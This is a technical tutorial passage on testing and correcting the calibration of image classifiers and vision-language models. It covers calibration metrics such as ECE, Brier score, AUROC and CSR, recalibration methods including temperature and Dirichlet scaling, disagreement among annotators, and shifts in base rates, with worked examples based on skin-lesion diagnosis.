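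Xiao and colleagues need that estimate because they have no labels showing which image descriptions are accurate. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the token probabilities of the description change. If the probabilities hardly change, the description probably depends more on patterns learned from text than on the picture. The estimate also rises when the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. It includes this concentration because a model can rely on the picture and still give similar probabilities to two readings of it.

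Both measures improved on average over thirteen sets of test questions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098 and AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.76. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071 and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.76. The strongest competing method, which trains a single confidence number, had an ECE of 0.167 on the smaller model. Asking for two ratings without the estimate of visual certainty gave 0.164, so splitting the rating alone barely improved on that method. Training took about 240 hours of computing time on an H200, a high-end AI chip, for the smaller model and 450 for the larger.

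Most of the test questions are maths or logic problems with diagrams, which have definite answers. The set closest to everyday photographs is A-OKVQA, where the larger model's AUROC rose only from 0.64 to 0.69 and its ECE, already low, stayed at about 0.06. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on ambiguous photographs.

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trained ratings depend on the description and reasoning they are meant to assess. They replaced either the description or the reasoning with a different version, kept everything else the same, and compared the model's probabilities for the eleven possible ratings. In the smaller model, replacing the image description left these probabilities nearly unchanged in about 40% of comparisons before VL-Calibration training and in 82–90% after it. Replacing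 the reasoning left them nearly unchanged in 18–23% of comparisons before training and in 34–48% after it.

An unchanged rating isn't always a fault, since two different descriptions of a picture can both be accurate. Other tests by Yang and colleagues give stronger evidence of a fault. Inserting a single mistake into a correct text lowered the trained models' average confidence by only 0.05 to 0.07. When the researchers blocked each model's access to everything it had written before the rating, average confidence fell by 0.04 and 0.08 in the untrained models but rose by 0.01 and 0.02 in the trained ones. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 57% of the smaller trained model's texts, but its confidence did not systematically drop after them.

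The two papers don't really contradict each other. The trained models' AUROC in Yang and colleagues' tables is still about 0.76, so the ratings carry information about which answers are right. That information presumably comes from the image and the question, which the model could still use when its own text was blocked. A test by Xiao and colleagues supports this. When they removed the images from a set of maths problems, the smaller trained model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, while the untrained model's fell only from 0.93 to 0.70.

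The trained number therefore seems to be a fair estimate of how likely the model is to get this type of question right, but a weak indicator of whether it made a mistake in a particular answer. That might be good enough for ambiguous photographs, because the uncertainty comes from the image itself. However, neither paper tested images that competent people disagree about.

### Repeated samples and several models

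To measure agreement, the tester sends the same image and prompt several times with the model's randomness switched on, and uses the share of replies that give the most common label as the confidence value. If seven of ten replies are "malignant", the confidence is 0.7. This requires running the model ten times instead of once.

The result depends on the randomness setting, called the sampling temperature. At a setting of 1, the model draws its tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so a model that gives malignant 60% and benign 40% produces "malignant" about 60% of the time. A setting of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives

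0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69

from exactly the same model. So seven "malignant" replies out of ten are no evidence that seven in ten dermatologists would agree.

If the label is a single token and the model answers immediately, sampling gives a noisy estimate of a probability that the model has already computed. With ten samples and a true value of 0.6, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.15. A tester who can read token probabilities should use them in this case, because doing so avoids the sampling error and costs less.

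Token probabilities become a less reliable measure of confidence when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Welch and colleagues compared confidence values with and without step-by-step reasoning on models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, using four sets of questions, one of which asked for the breed of a pet in a photograph. The probability of the answer's tokens was often the best way to rank answers by how likely they were to be correct when the models didn't reason first, but it ranked them considerably worse when they did, even where accuracy improved. Welch and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning usually settling on a conclusion before the model writes its answer. The token probability then mostly measures whether the answer fits that reasoning. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches, but the model's reasoning converged on 3, and the probability of the wrong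 answer climbed as it did.

Agreement among ten samples stayed reliable with reasoning, and often became more reliable. This makes sense because each sample reasons afresh, and an unclear picture can lead different chains of reasoning to different labels. For free-text answers, some methods also group replies by meaning. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) reports that such methods scored slightly higher than its own single-pass measure on some datasets, but required much more computation.

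A model that ignores the image can give the same wrong answer every time, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is reliable. Sinhal and colleagues got useful results from agreement across five versions of a prompt, but they cite work by Sadanandan and Behzadan in which a medical model was almost perfectly consistent while barely using the image.

Using several models can expose some of these errors. For a conventional classifier, the tester trains the same kind of network perhaps five times from different random starting points, runs each image through all of them and averages the softmax outputs. It's best to record the spread of the outputs separately, because networks that disagree can produce the same average as networks that agree. Using five networks takes five times as much training and five times as much computation per image.

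Few testers can train several vision-language models, but many can send one image to several companies' models and compare their answers. Agreement among these models is weaker evidence if the same images are hard for all of them. In the sketch study by Cash and colleagues, ChatGPT and Gemini tended to do well on the same words, with a correlation of 0.59. This doesn't show that they made the same wrong guesses, but it would be unwise to treat two such models' answers as independent.

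### Choosing by access

For a conventional classifier, the top softmax probability is the natural confidence value to start with. Training a few more copies of the network is worth the money mainly when unfamiliar inputs are likely, because a single network can assign a high probability to the wrong class on those inputs.

For an open vision-language model, or a service that returns token probabilities, the best confidence value to try first is the probability at the token where the possible labels start to differ, with the model answering without reasoning beforehand. If the task needs written reasoning, agreement among about ten sampled answers is a safer measure.

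If the system returns only text, agreement among samples is again the better choice when the budget allows it. Otherwise the tester must use stated confidence, requested separately for each answer. A trial on a few hundred labelled images will show whether the stated number varies and whether it is lower on wrong answers. If nearly every reply contains the same number, the tester should change the prompt, and if that doesn't help, stop using the number. MedGemma's results are a reason to run the same trial on token probabilities. Phone photographs also need a brightness check before they reach the model, because none of the values Ferdous measured adequately indicated that a picture was too dark to read.

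## Measuring whether confidence tracks accuracy

Once every answer has a reference label and a confidence value, a tester can check whether high confidence goes with right answers. An invented test with 800 clear images and 200 ambiguous ones shows how this check works and how it can mislead. Two classifiers, A and B, give the same labels. Each gets 95% of the clear images and 60% of the ambiguous ones right, for a total of 760 + 120 = 880 right answers out of 1,000, or 88%. They differ only in their confidence. A reports 0.88 for every image, while B reports 0.95 for clear images and 0.60 for ambiguous ones.

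### Running the test

The tester first sets aside a test set of images that were not used to train or adjust the classifier, since a network can be far more accurate on images it has memorised than on new ones. Two photographs of the same lesion belong together, either both in the test set or both outside it.

Next, the tester marks which images are ambiguous, before running the classifier. With 20 or more votes per image, the tester could mark every image whose most popular label got less than 80% of the votes. The exact cutoff matters less than fixing it in advance. If the tester marked images after seeing which ones the classifier got wrong, accuracy on the marked images would be low because of how they were chosen, and almost any classifier would look overconfident on them. If the tester marked images that got low confidence, the test would leave out ambiguous images on which the classifier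 was very confident, which are the most important ones to include.

The tester then runs the classifier and records whether each answer matches the chosen reference label. The tester groups answers with similar confidence into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and computes the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin. If the reference is a probability, ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't apply, and *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes a generalised version.

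A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. A has one point, at 0.88 on both axes, and B has two, at 0.95 and 0.60. All three lie on the diagonal, so the diagram for the whole test set shows no miscalibration in either classifier. Printing the number of answers beside each point is helpful because accuracy measured on only five answers can vary widely by chance.

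### Four metrics

ECE condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. For A, the only nonempty bin has a gap of |0.88 − 0.88| = 0. For B, both gaps are also 0, so both classifiers have a perfect ECE of 0.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

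Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Here c_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A's score is 0.88 × 0.12² + 0.12 × 0.88² ≈ 0.106, and the same calculation for B gives 0.086.

Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y_i ln c_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − c_i)]

A scores 0.367 and B scores 0.293, where lower is again better. A wrong answer given at 0.99 adds 4.6 to the sum, one given at 0.9999 adds 9.2, and one given at exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite. In the Brier score, a single answer can add at most 1 to the sum. Both formulas here score only the confidence in the chosen label. Other versions score the probabilities of all the labels, so a tester's figure is comparable with a published one only if both use the same version.

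Error-detection AUROC depends only on how the confidence values rank a random right answer and a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

For A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. B gives 0.95 to 760 of the 880 right answers and 0.60 to 80 of the 120 wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence with probability 760/880 × 80/120 ≈ 0.576, and the wrong answer does with probability 120/880 × 40/120 ≈ 0.045. The remaining 0.379 are ties, which count as half, so B's AUROC is 0.576 + 0.379/2 ≈ 0.77.

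### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than the true probability. The Brier score has this property. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the classifier reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q = p. For an ambiguous image with p = 0.6, reporting 0.60 gives an expected score of 0.24, reporting 0.88 gives 0.318 and reporting 1 gives 0.40. Log loss is also proper, because its expected value is lowest at q = p.

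Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the tester averaged the difference |c_i − y_i| without squaring it. The expected score would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which for p = 0.6 equals 0.6 − 0.2q. A report of 0.60 would score 0.48, while a report of 1 would get a better (lower) score of 0.40. Training a classifier on this score would therefore push it towards claiming certainty whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong.

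ECE isn't proper either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a model can get an ECE of 0 by always predicting the overall frequency, which is what A does. It recommends splitting a proper score into two parts, calibration and refinement. For the Brier score, the calibration part is the average squared gap between each confidence value and the accuracy of the answers that received it. Refinement is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the same groups of answers, and it is lower when the confidence values separate easy inputs from hard ones. Both classifiers have a calibration part of 0, so the difference between 0.106 and 0.086 comes from refinement.

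A Brier score also depends on how hard the inputs are, so scores from different test sets aren't comparable. Reporting 50% every time always scores 0.25, which provides a baseline. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, ChatGPT's confidence in its ECG readings scored 0.230 and Gemini's scored 0.400. Gemini's reports were less useful than a constant 50%, and ChatGPT's were only slightly more useful.

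### Repeating the test on ambiguous images alone

The two classifiers look very different on the 200 ambiguous images:

| | A, all images | B, all images | A, ambiguous only | B, ambiguous only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average confidence | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.106 | 0.086 | 0.318 | 0.240 |
| Log loss | 0.367 | 0.293 | 0.925 | 0.673 |
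| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A is 28 points overconfident on the 200 ambiguous images, where a wrong number is most likely to mislead someone. Its overall ECE is still 0 because it is 7 points underconfident on the 800 clear images, and the two errors cancel (200 × 28 = 800 × 7). On the ambiguous images, A's Brier score is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always reporting 50%. A reports the same confidence for both kinds of image, so more data or finer bins would not expose the problem. Only the marks made beforehand can separate the two kinds.

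A's perfect overall ECE also depends on the mix of images. In a clinic where half the images are ambiguous, A's accuracy would fall to 77.5% but its reported confidence would stay at 88%, a gap of more than 10 points. B would stay calibrated whatever the mix.

B also has a weakness, shown only in the last row of the table. Its AUROC on ambiguous images alone is 0.5, because it gives them all the same confidence. Its overall AUROC of 0.77 comes entirely from telling clear images from ambiguous ones. A doctor could therefore use B's confidence to identify which lesions are hard cases, but not to work out which of those B got wrong.

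Real systems often resemble A. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which language models were overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. Any system whose confidence varies too little with difficulty will show this pattern. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that the confidence of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, varied less with task difficulty than people's did.

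Testers can divide a test set by class as well as by ambiguity. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of models that classify clinical conditions, found a much higher calibration error for the positive class than for the negative class. With enough data, testers could also compare calibration across cameras, hospitals or skin tones.

### Sampling error

Testing a subset leaves fewer images to measure accuracy on. With 200 ambiguous images and an accuracy of 60%, the 95% interval is

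0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.07

So true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. That range is narrow enough to show that A's 0.88 is too high, but a classifier that reported 0.65 would pass the test and might still be 12 points overconfident. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way takes about 1,000 ambiguous images, which means collecting about 5,000 images if one in five is ambiguous. Adding extra ambiguous images and giving them less weight in the overall figures usually takes less work.

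Sampling error also inflates ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier reports confidences around 0.60 on the 200 ambiguous images, and the tester sorts its answers into ten bins of 20. By chance alone, the accuracy in each bin will differ from the true value by about 9 percentage points on average. ECE averages the absolute differences, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel, and the classifier will have an ECE of about 0.09 instead of 0. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) also notes that ECE is a biased estimate of the true calibration error and depends strongly on the number of bins.

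A simulation can show how much of a measured ECE is due to chance. The tester keeps the classifier's confidence values but draws the outcomes at random, so that an answer with confidence 0.7 counts as right with probability 0.7. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of ECE values a perfectly calibrated system would get on a test set of that size. A measured value within that range is not evidence of miscalibration.

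The number of wrong answers in the test set is often the main limit on how precisely AUROC can be estimated. Testers usually compute a confidence interval with the bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a new test set of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and recompute the metric each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

### How bins change the result

Wide bins reduce the noise but can hide real errors. Suppose a third classifier, C, gives the same labels as A and B but reports 0.89 for clear images and 0.84 for ambiguous ones. With bins 0.10 wide, all its answers fall between 0.80 and 0.90. Their average confidence is 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.88, which equals their accuracy, so C's ECE is 0. With bins 0.05 wide, the two kinds of image fall into separate bins, and

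ECE = 0.8 × |0.95 − 0.89| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.84| = 0.096

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this problem generally, as opposite errors hidden within a bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains it by showing that the squared form of binned calibration error equals the error of a simplified classifier that reports each bin's average instead of the original values. In the wide bins, the simplified version of C reports 0.88 for every input, which makes it identical to A.

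C's AUROC is 0.77, the same as B's, because the two rank the images in the same order. Its Brier score of 0.100 lies between the scores of A and B. The Brier score uses the original confidence values, so the choice of bins doesn't affect it.

No number of bins is right in general. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* notes that no method can reliably estimate the squared form of ECE from a finite sample without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence. The same limit applies to the calibration part of the Brier score, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls free of binning. Its definition doesn't need bins, but if every answer has a slightly different confidence value, the tester still has to pool or smooth answers with similar confidence to estimate accuracy at each level.

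Models tend to repeat a few round numbers when they state their confidence, which can make expected calibration error (ECE) depend on how the answers are binned. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the stated values were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved a large share of the answers into a different bin. With so few distinct values, the tester can avoid the problem by giving each value its own bin.

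*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) used ECESweep for continuous values. This method keeps adding bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next higher one, on the assumption that such a fall is probably due to noise. It could therefore choose a poor number of bins for a system that really is less accurate at higher confidence.

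The number of bins sometimes hardly matters. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared ways to correct the confidence of models that label every pixel of an image, and the methods ranked the same from 20 to 50 bins. Having so many labels per image probably helps keep the ranking stable. With a few hundred ambiguous images, the tester should compute ECE with several different bin counts and be wary of any conclusion that depends on the count.

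### "Beyond ECE" and rare confident mistakes

Another objection to ECE is that it treats a 5-point gap between confidence and accuracy as equally serious at every confidence level. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) argues that such a gap matters much more at high confidence. A classifier that reports 0.55 and is right 50% of the time makes 50 mistakes per hundred answers, when its confidence implied 45. One that reports 0.95 and is right 90% of the time makes 10 mistakes when its confidence implied 5, which is twice as many as its users would expect.

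They propose a metric called the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR):

CSR = (1/N) Σ 1 / (1 − c_i), summed over the wrong answers only

A calibrated classifier makes one mistake in every 20 answers given at 0.95 confidence, so a wrong answer at 0.95 counts as 20. By the same rule, a wrong answer at 0.60 counts as 2.5. The CSR is the sum of these counts divided by N, the number of answers, and should be about 1 for a calibrated classifier. B made 40 mistakes at 0.95 and 80 at 0.60 in 1,000 answers, so its CSR is (40 × 20 + 80 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 1. A CSR of 10 means that a calibrated classifier would need a test set ten times as large to make a similar set of mistakes.

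The paper's main proof shows that if a classifier makes at least one mistake, some set of confidence values gives it an ECE below 1/N and a CSR above any chosen number. The construction starts with confidence values that match the accuracy in every bin, then raises one wrong answer's confidence almost to 1. If B reported a confidence of 0.9999 instead of 0.95 for one of its mistakes on a clear image, its ECE with ten bins would rise from 0 to only 0.00005, while its CSR would rise from 1 to about 11.

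However, CSR doesn't distinguish A from B over all 1,000 images, because A's CSR is also exactly 1. A's overconfidence shows only when the ambiguous images are measured separately, where its CSR is 3.3. The paper therefore pairs CSR with confidence-weighted accuracy, which is total confidence on right answers divided by total confidence on all answers. This is 0.88 for A and 0.90 for B, a small difference considering how much more useful B's reports are. AUROC shows the contrast more clearly.

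Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested CSR on 15 datasets with XGBoost, a widely used classifier built from decision trees. CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1 on six datasets, compared with the two or three or so expected by chance. That number rose to eleven after isotonic regression, a common correction method that can set confidence to exactly 0 or 1. They also convert CSR into a "risk probability", which reflects how unusual the result would be for a calibrated classifier. They present it as the probability that the confidence values are risky, but it isn't the probability that this classifier is overconfident.

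CSR needs care on ambiguous inputs because one wrong reference label can raise it as much as one real mistake, and reference labels are least dependable on these inputs. It also has no finite value if any wrong answer has a confidence of exactly 1, and vision-language models that state their confidence may well report 100%. The tester can cap confidence at, say, 0.999, but then the cap largely determines the result. A high CSR is best treated as a reason to examine the most confident mistakes one by one.

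### Comparing machines with people

*Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans*, by Wang, Thai and Moore, compares commercial object recognisers with people. To get photographs that were not already online, the researchers asked 100 online workers to take 15 pictures each in and around their homes, and kept 1,208. Microsoft Azure, Facebook Detectron2, Amazon Rekognition and Google Vision labelled the objects in each picture and gave a confidence for each label. A group of people did the same.

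The post has no date. It uses the name Facebook, which the parent company dropped in 2021, and the Moore Accuracy Lab's *People* page lists Wang and Thai as alumni. The recognisers are therefore probably several years old, and the figures are mainly of historical interest:

| | Confidence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognisers, all labels | 46% | 44% |
| People, all labels | 75% | 66% |
| Recognisers, labels at 80% confidence or more | 90% | 63% |
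| People, labels at 80% confidence or more | 94% | 70% |

Over all labels, the recognisers look almost perfectly calibrated, and better calibrated than people. But on their confident labels they were overconfident by 27 points, slightly more than people were. The recognisers listed many objects for each picture, including unlikely ones, while people named only what they thought was probably there. If more than about one in eight of the recognisers' labels were confident, the rest must have been underconfident on average, and the two errors largely cancelled out, as they do for classifier A.

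The accuracy figures measure expected agreement among people, so a correct label can score badly if few people would think of it. Wang and colleagues paid a separate group of judges to estimate what percentage of people would report each label. For a picture of a remote control, people answered "remote" and "buttons", while Google Vision gave "indoor" with 87% confidence and "font" with 75%. Some of the recognisers' overconfidence may therefore come from labels that were correct but unusual.

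A newer comparison by Cash and colleagues used text instead of pictures. In early 2025, 110 people and four chatbots played a trivia game in which they had to say whether a true number was above or below a given value. Each chatbot played 100 times. After 22 questions, the players estimated how many they had got right:

| | Correct | Estimate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 11.5 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
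| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

Haiku overestimated its score by only half a question on average, but its confidence in individual answers identified its mistakes no better than chance. Gemini overestimated its score by almost seven questions, yet its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better than people's did. People's AUROC of 0.50 is weaker evidence of poor self-assessment than it seems, because guessing would get 11 of the 22 questions right, and someone who is guessing can't tell which guesses are correct.

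## Correcting miscalibrated confidence

If a test shows that answers given at 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, the tester can correct the confidence values without retraining the classifier. This correction, called recalibration, requires a calibration set of labelled inputs that the classifier did not train on. The tester uses this set to fit a formula that turns the original logits or confidence values into better-calibrated confidence values. Since the classifier doesn't change, the tester can save its logits once and try several formulas on them. The tester needs separate inputs for the final check, because a correction tends to look better than it is on the inputs used to fit it.

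### Four ways to adjust the numbers

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With two labels whose logits differ by d, the confidence is:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

At T = 1, which applies no correction, a difference of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.90. At T = 2, the difference shrinks to 1.1 and the confidence to 0.75. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, which suits an underconfident model. To find T, the tester computes the log loss on the calibration set at many temperatures and keeps the temperature with the lowest loss. If every image had a difference of 2.2 and the classifier got 75% of them right, the best temperature would be 2.

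Temperature scaling never changes the label, because the highest logit stays the highest. With two labels, it also keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, since an input whose logits differ by 2.2 stays above one whose logits differ by 1.5 at any temperature. Error-detection AUROC depends only on that order, so discrimination does not improve.

With three or more labels, changing the temperature can slightly alter how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one image has a single serious rival label, with a logit 2.0 below the top one, and another image has two rivals, each 2.8 below. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.88 and 0.89, but at T = 2 they are 0.73 and 0.67. Such shifts could help or harm discrimination, so a tester shouldn't count on them.

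*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) proposed temperature scaling to correct overconfident networks and found that it was the simplest of the methods compared and often the most effective. The networks tested are now outdated, but temperature scaling is still the usual starting point.

Platt scaling multiplies the difference by one fitted number, a, and adds another, b:

confidence in "malignant" = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × d + b)))

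Here d is the malignant logit minus the benign one. The offset b shifts every prediction towards the same label, so it can change the predicted label for some inputs. With a = 1 and b = −1, a lesion with d = 0.4 goes from "malignant, 60%" to "benign, 65%". With more than two labels, each logit gets its own multiplier and offset.

Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a fixed formula. The tester sorts the calibration answers by confidence and replaces each confidence value with the accuracy observed at that value, merging neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. If equally large groups at 0.70 and 0.80 are right 65% and 61% of the time, both get 0.63. The method can fit any pattern in which accuracy rises with confidence, but merging gives the same corrected confidence to answers that originally had different ones. Steps based on small groups are also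 unreliable. For example, a top group with only 20 answers, all of them right, gets a corrected confidence of 100%.

*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dirichlet calibration, which computes each new logit from a weighted sum of all the old ones plus an offset. This lets it move probability between particular labels, for example from melanoma to ordinary mole if the classifier tends to mistake ordinary moles for melanoma. It fits 110 numbers for ten labels. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that matrix scaling, which uses the same kind of transformation, can overfit when there are many labels, because calibration sets are usually small. Dirichlet calibration adds a penalty to limit overfitting.

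| Method | Numbers fitted for K labels | Can change the label? | Effect on the order of inputs by confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | No | None with two labels, small shifts with more |
| Platt scaling | 2 for two labels, otherwise 2K | Yes | Can change it |
| Isotonic regression on the top confidence | One per step | No | Creates ties but never reverses the order |
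| Dirichlet calibration | K² + K | Yes | Can change it |

### Why voted labels make the temperature too low

All four methods need labels to fit to, and testers normally use voted labels. Tao and colleagues show that this leaves confidence too high on ambiguous inputs. Suppose a calibration set contains many lesions that 70% of dermatologists call malignant, and the classifier gives each a logit difference of 2.2 in favour of malignant. The log loss at four temperatures is:

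| Temperature | Confidence | Loss on voted labels | Loss on the 70/30 split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The voted label is "malignant" for all of these lesions, so the loss on voted labels keeps falling as the temperature drops and confidence approaches 100%. The loss against the annotator distribution is lowest at a temperature of 2.6, where confidence is 70%, the share of dermatologists who agree with that label. The whole calibration set shares one temperature. Confident mistakes on other images raise the fitted value, but the ambiguous images still make it lower than it should be.

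Tao and colleagues compared corrections fitted to voted labels with corrections fitted to the annotator distribution on CIFAR-10H, using 5,000 images for fitting and the other 5,000 for testing. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 97.3% accuracy, fitting to voted labels gave a temperature of 2.03, and fitting to the annotator distribution gave 3.18. On an image with two plausible labels and a logit difference of 4, these temperatures give confidences of 0.88 and 0.78 in the higher-scoring label.

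Their toy dataset is a more extreme case. The correction lowered ECE on voted labels but raised it on labels drawn from the annotator distribution. Of the dataset's three clusters of points, the outer two have certain labels and the middle one is split 70/30. Fitting to voted labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which raised confidence when it should have fallen, turning a correct report of 70% into 80%. Most of the remaining error on drawn labels came from the middle cluster. Platt scaling had almost the same effect, with a final ECE of 0.68% on voted labels and 9.70% on drawn ones. A tester with only the voted labels would conclude that both corrections had worked.

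This reversal did not occur in the paper's eight tests on larger datasets, which paired four datasets with two models each. Temperature scaling on voted labels lowered the drawn-label ECE in all eight, because the networks were so overconfident that even a temperature that was too low helped. But it left much of the error in place. On CIFAR-10H with ResNet-50, for example, the ECE fell only from 4.97% to 4.29%.

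Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible formula, did worse than temperature scaling in seven of the eight tests when fitted to voted labels. Adding more calibration images didn't help either, because the labels still omitted the disagreement among annotators.

### Three remedies and the labels they need

Tao and colleagues propose three corrections for different amounts of annotation. One of them, Dirichlet-Soft, requires the annotators' vote shares for each calibration image. It is ordinary Dirichlet calibration, except that it minimises the loss against those shares instead of the voted label. It reduced drawn-label ECE by 55–87% compared with temperature scaling on voted labels.

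Monte Carlo temperature scaling needs only one label per image if that label comes from a randomly chosen annotator. Across many images that annotators split 70/30 between "malignant" and "benign", about 70% of the sampled labels will be "malignant", so the average loss is lowest at about the same temperature as with the full distribution of annotators' labels. In all eight tests, ECE was within 0.6 percentage points of the full-distribution result. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 calibration images were enough for a stable result.

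A hospital could therefore divide a few hundred photographs at random among its dermatologists and have each photograph labelled once. That costs less than collecting several opinions per image for a vote. If one dermatologist labelled everything, the temperature would reflect only that person's habits, not their disagreement with colleagues. Single labels also can't show which images are ambiguous, so the test set still needs several labels per image.

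Label-smooth temperature scaling works with voted labels alone. It uses the classifier's average confidence in the voted labels to estimate how much annotators agree. If that average is 80% and there are ten labels, it spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all ten, so the target for each image is 0.82 for the voted label and 0.02 for each of the others. It then fits a temperature to these targets. Reported reductions in ECE ranged from 9% to 77%.

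The drawn-label ECE for one model on each dataset was:

| Dataset and model | No correction | Temperature, voted labels | Temperature, one random annotator | Dirichlet-Soft | Label-smooth temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | 27.8% | 10.6% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet | 25.9% | 18.7% | 10.1% | 8.4% | 9.3% |
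| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.6% | 22.3% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The skin-lesion datasets ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST use simulated votes, so tests on them can't show whether a correction works on the lesions that real dermatologists disagree about. On the two datasets with real votes, Dirichlet-Soft reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 71–84%, and the label-smooth method reduced it by 47–77%. These results are better evidence of how well the methods work, although neither dataset is medical.

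The label-smooth method is also the riskiest of the three, because it estimates disagreement among people from the confidence values it is meant to correct. For one ISIC 2019 model, it produced a temperature of 3.98, compared with 2.68 based on the annotator distribution, and reduced ECE by only 9%. A tester who can get even one independent label per image has little reason to use it.

The correction with the lowest ECE isn't always the best. Isotonic regression fitted to the annotator distribution reduced the ISIC 2019 EfficientNet's ECE to 1.8%, compared with 8.4% for Dirichlet-Soft. But its Brier score, computed over all the labels, was worse, at 0.539 compared with 0.518. ECE evaluates only the average confidence in the top label, but a dermatologist who sees "melanoma, 55%" also needs to know whether the other 45% is for an ordinary mole or another cancer.

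All three remedies match confidence to expert opinion. If the confidence is supposed to mean the chance of cancer, the tester should fit the correction to biopsy results instead. One biopsy result per lesion is enough, for the same reason that one randomly chosen annotator is enough.

### When the base rate changes

A correction fitted in one place can be badly wrong in another, even with the same classifier and camera. The most predictable cause is a change in the base rate, the share of inputs that truly belong to a category.

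Suppose a classifier is calibrated on 10,000 test lesions, half of them malignant, and reports "malignant, 90%" for 900 of the 5,000 malignant lesions (18%) and 100 of the 5,000 benign ones (2%). The 90% is correct because 900 of those 1,000 lesions are malignant.

A screening clinic then uses the classifier on 10,000 lesions of which only 1%, or 100, are malignant. If each class looks the same as before, the classifier will report 90% for 18 malignant lesions and for 198 of the 9,900 benign ones. The chance that one of these lesions is malignant is

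18 / (18 + 198) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. Even a calibrated report of 99.9% would mean only about 91% in this clinic.

In general, if p is the calibrated probability of malignancy, π the old base rate and π′ the new one, the corrected probability is

p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

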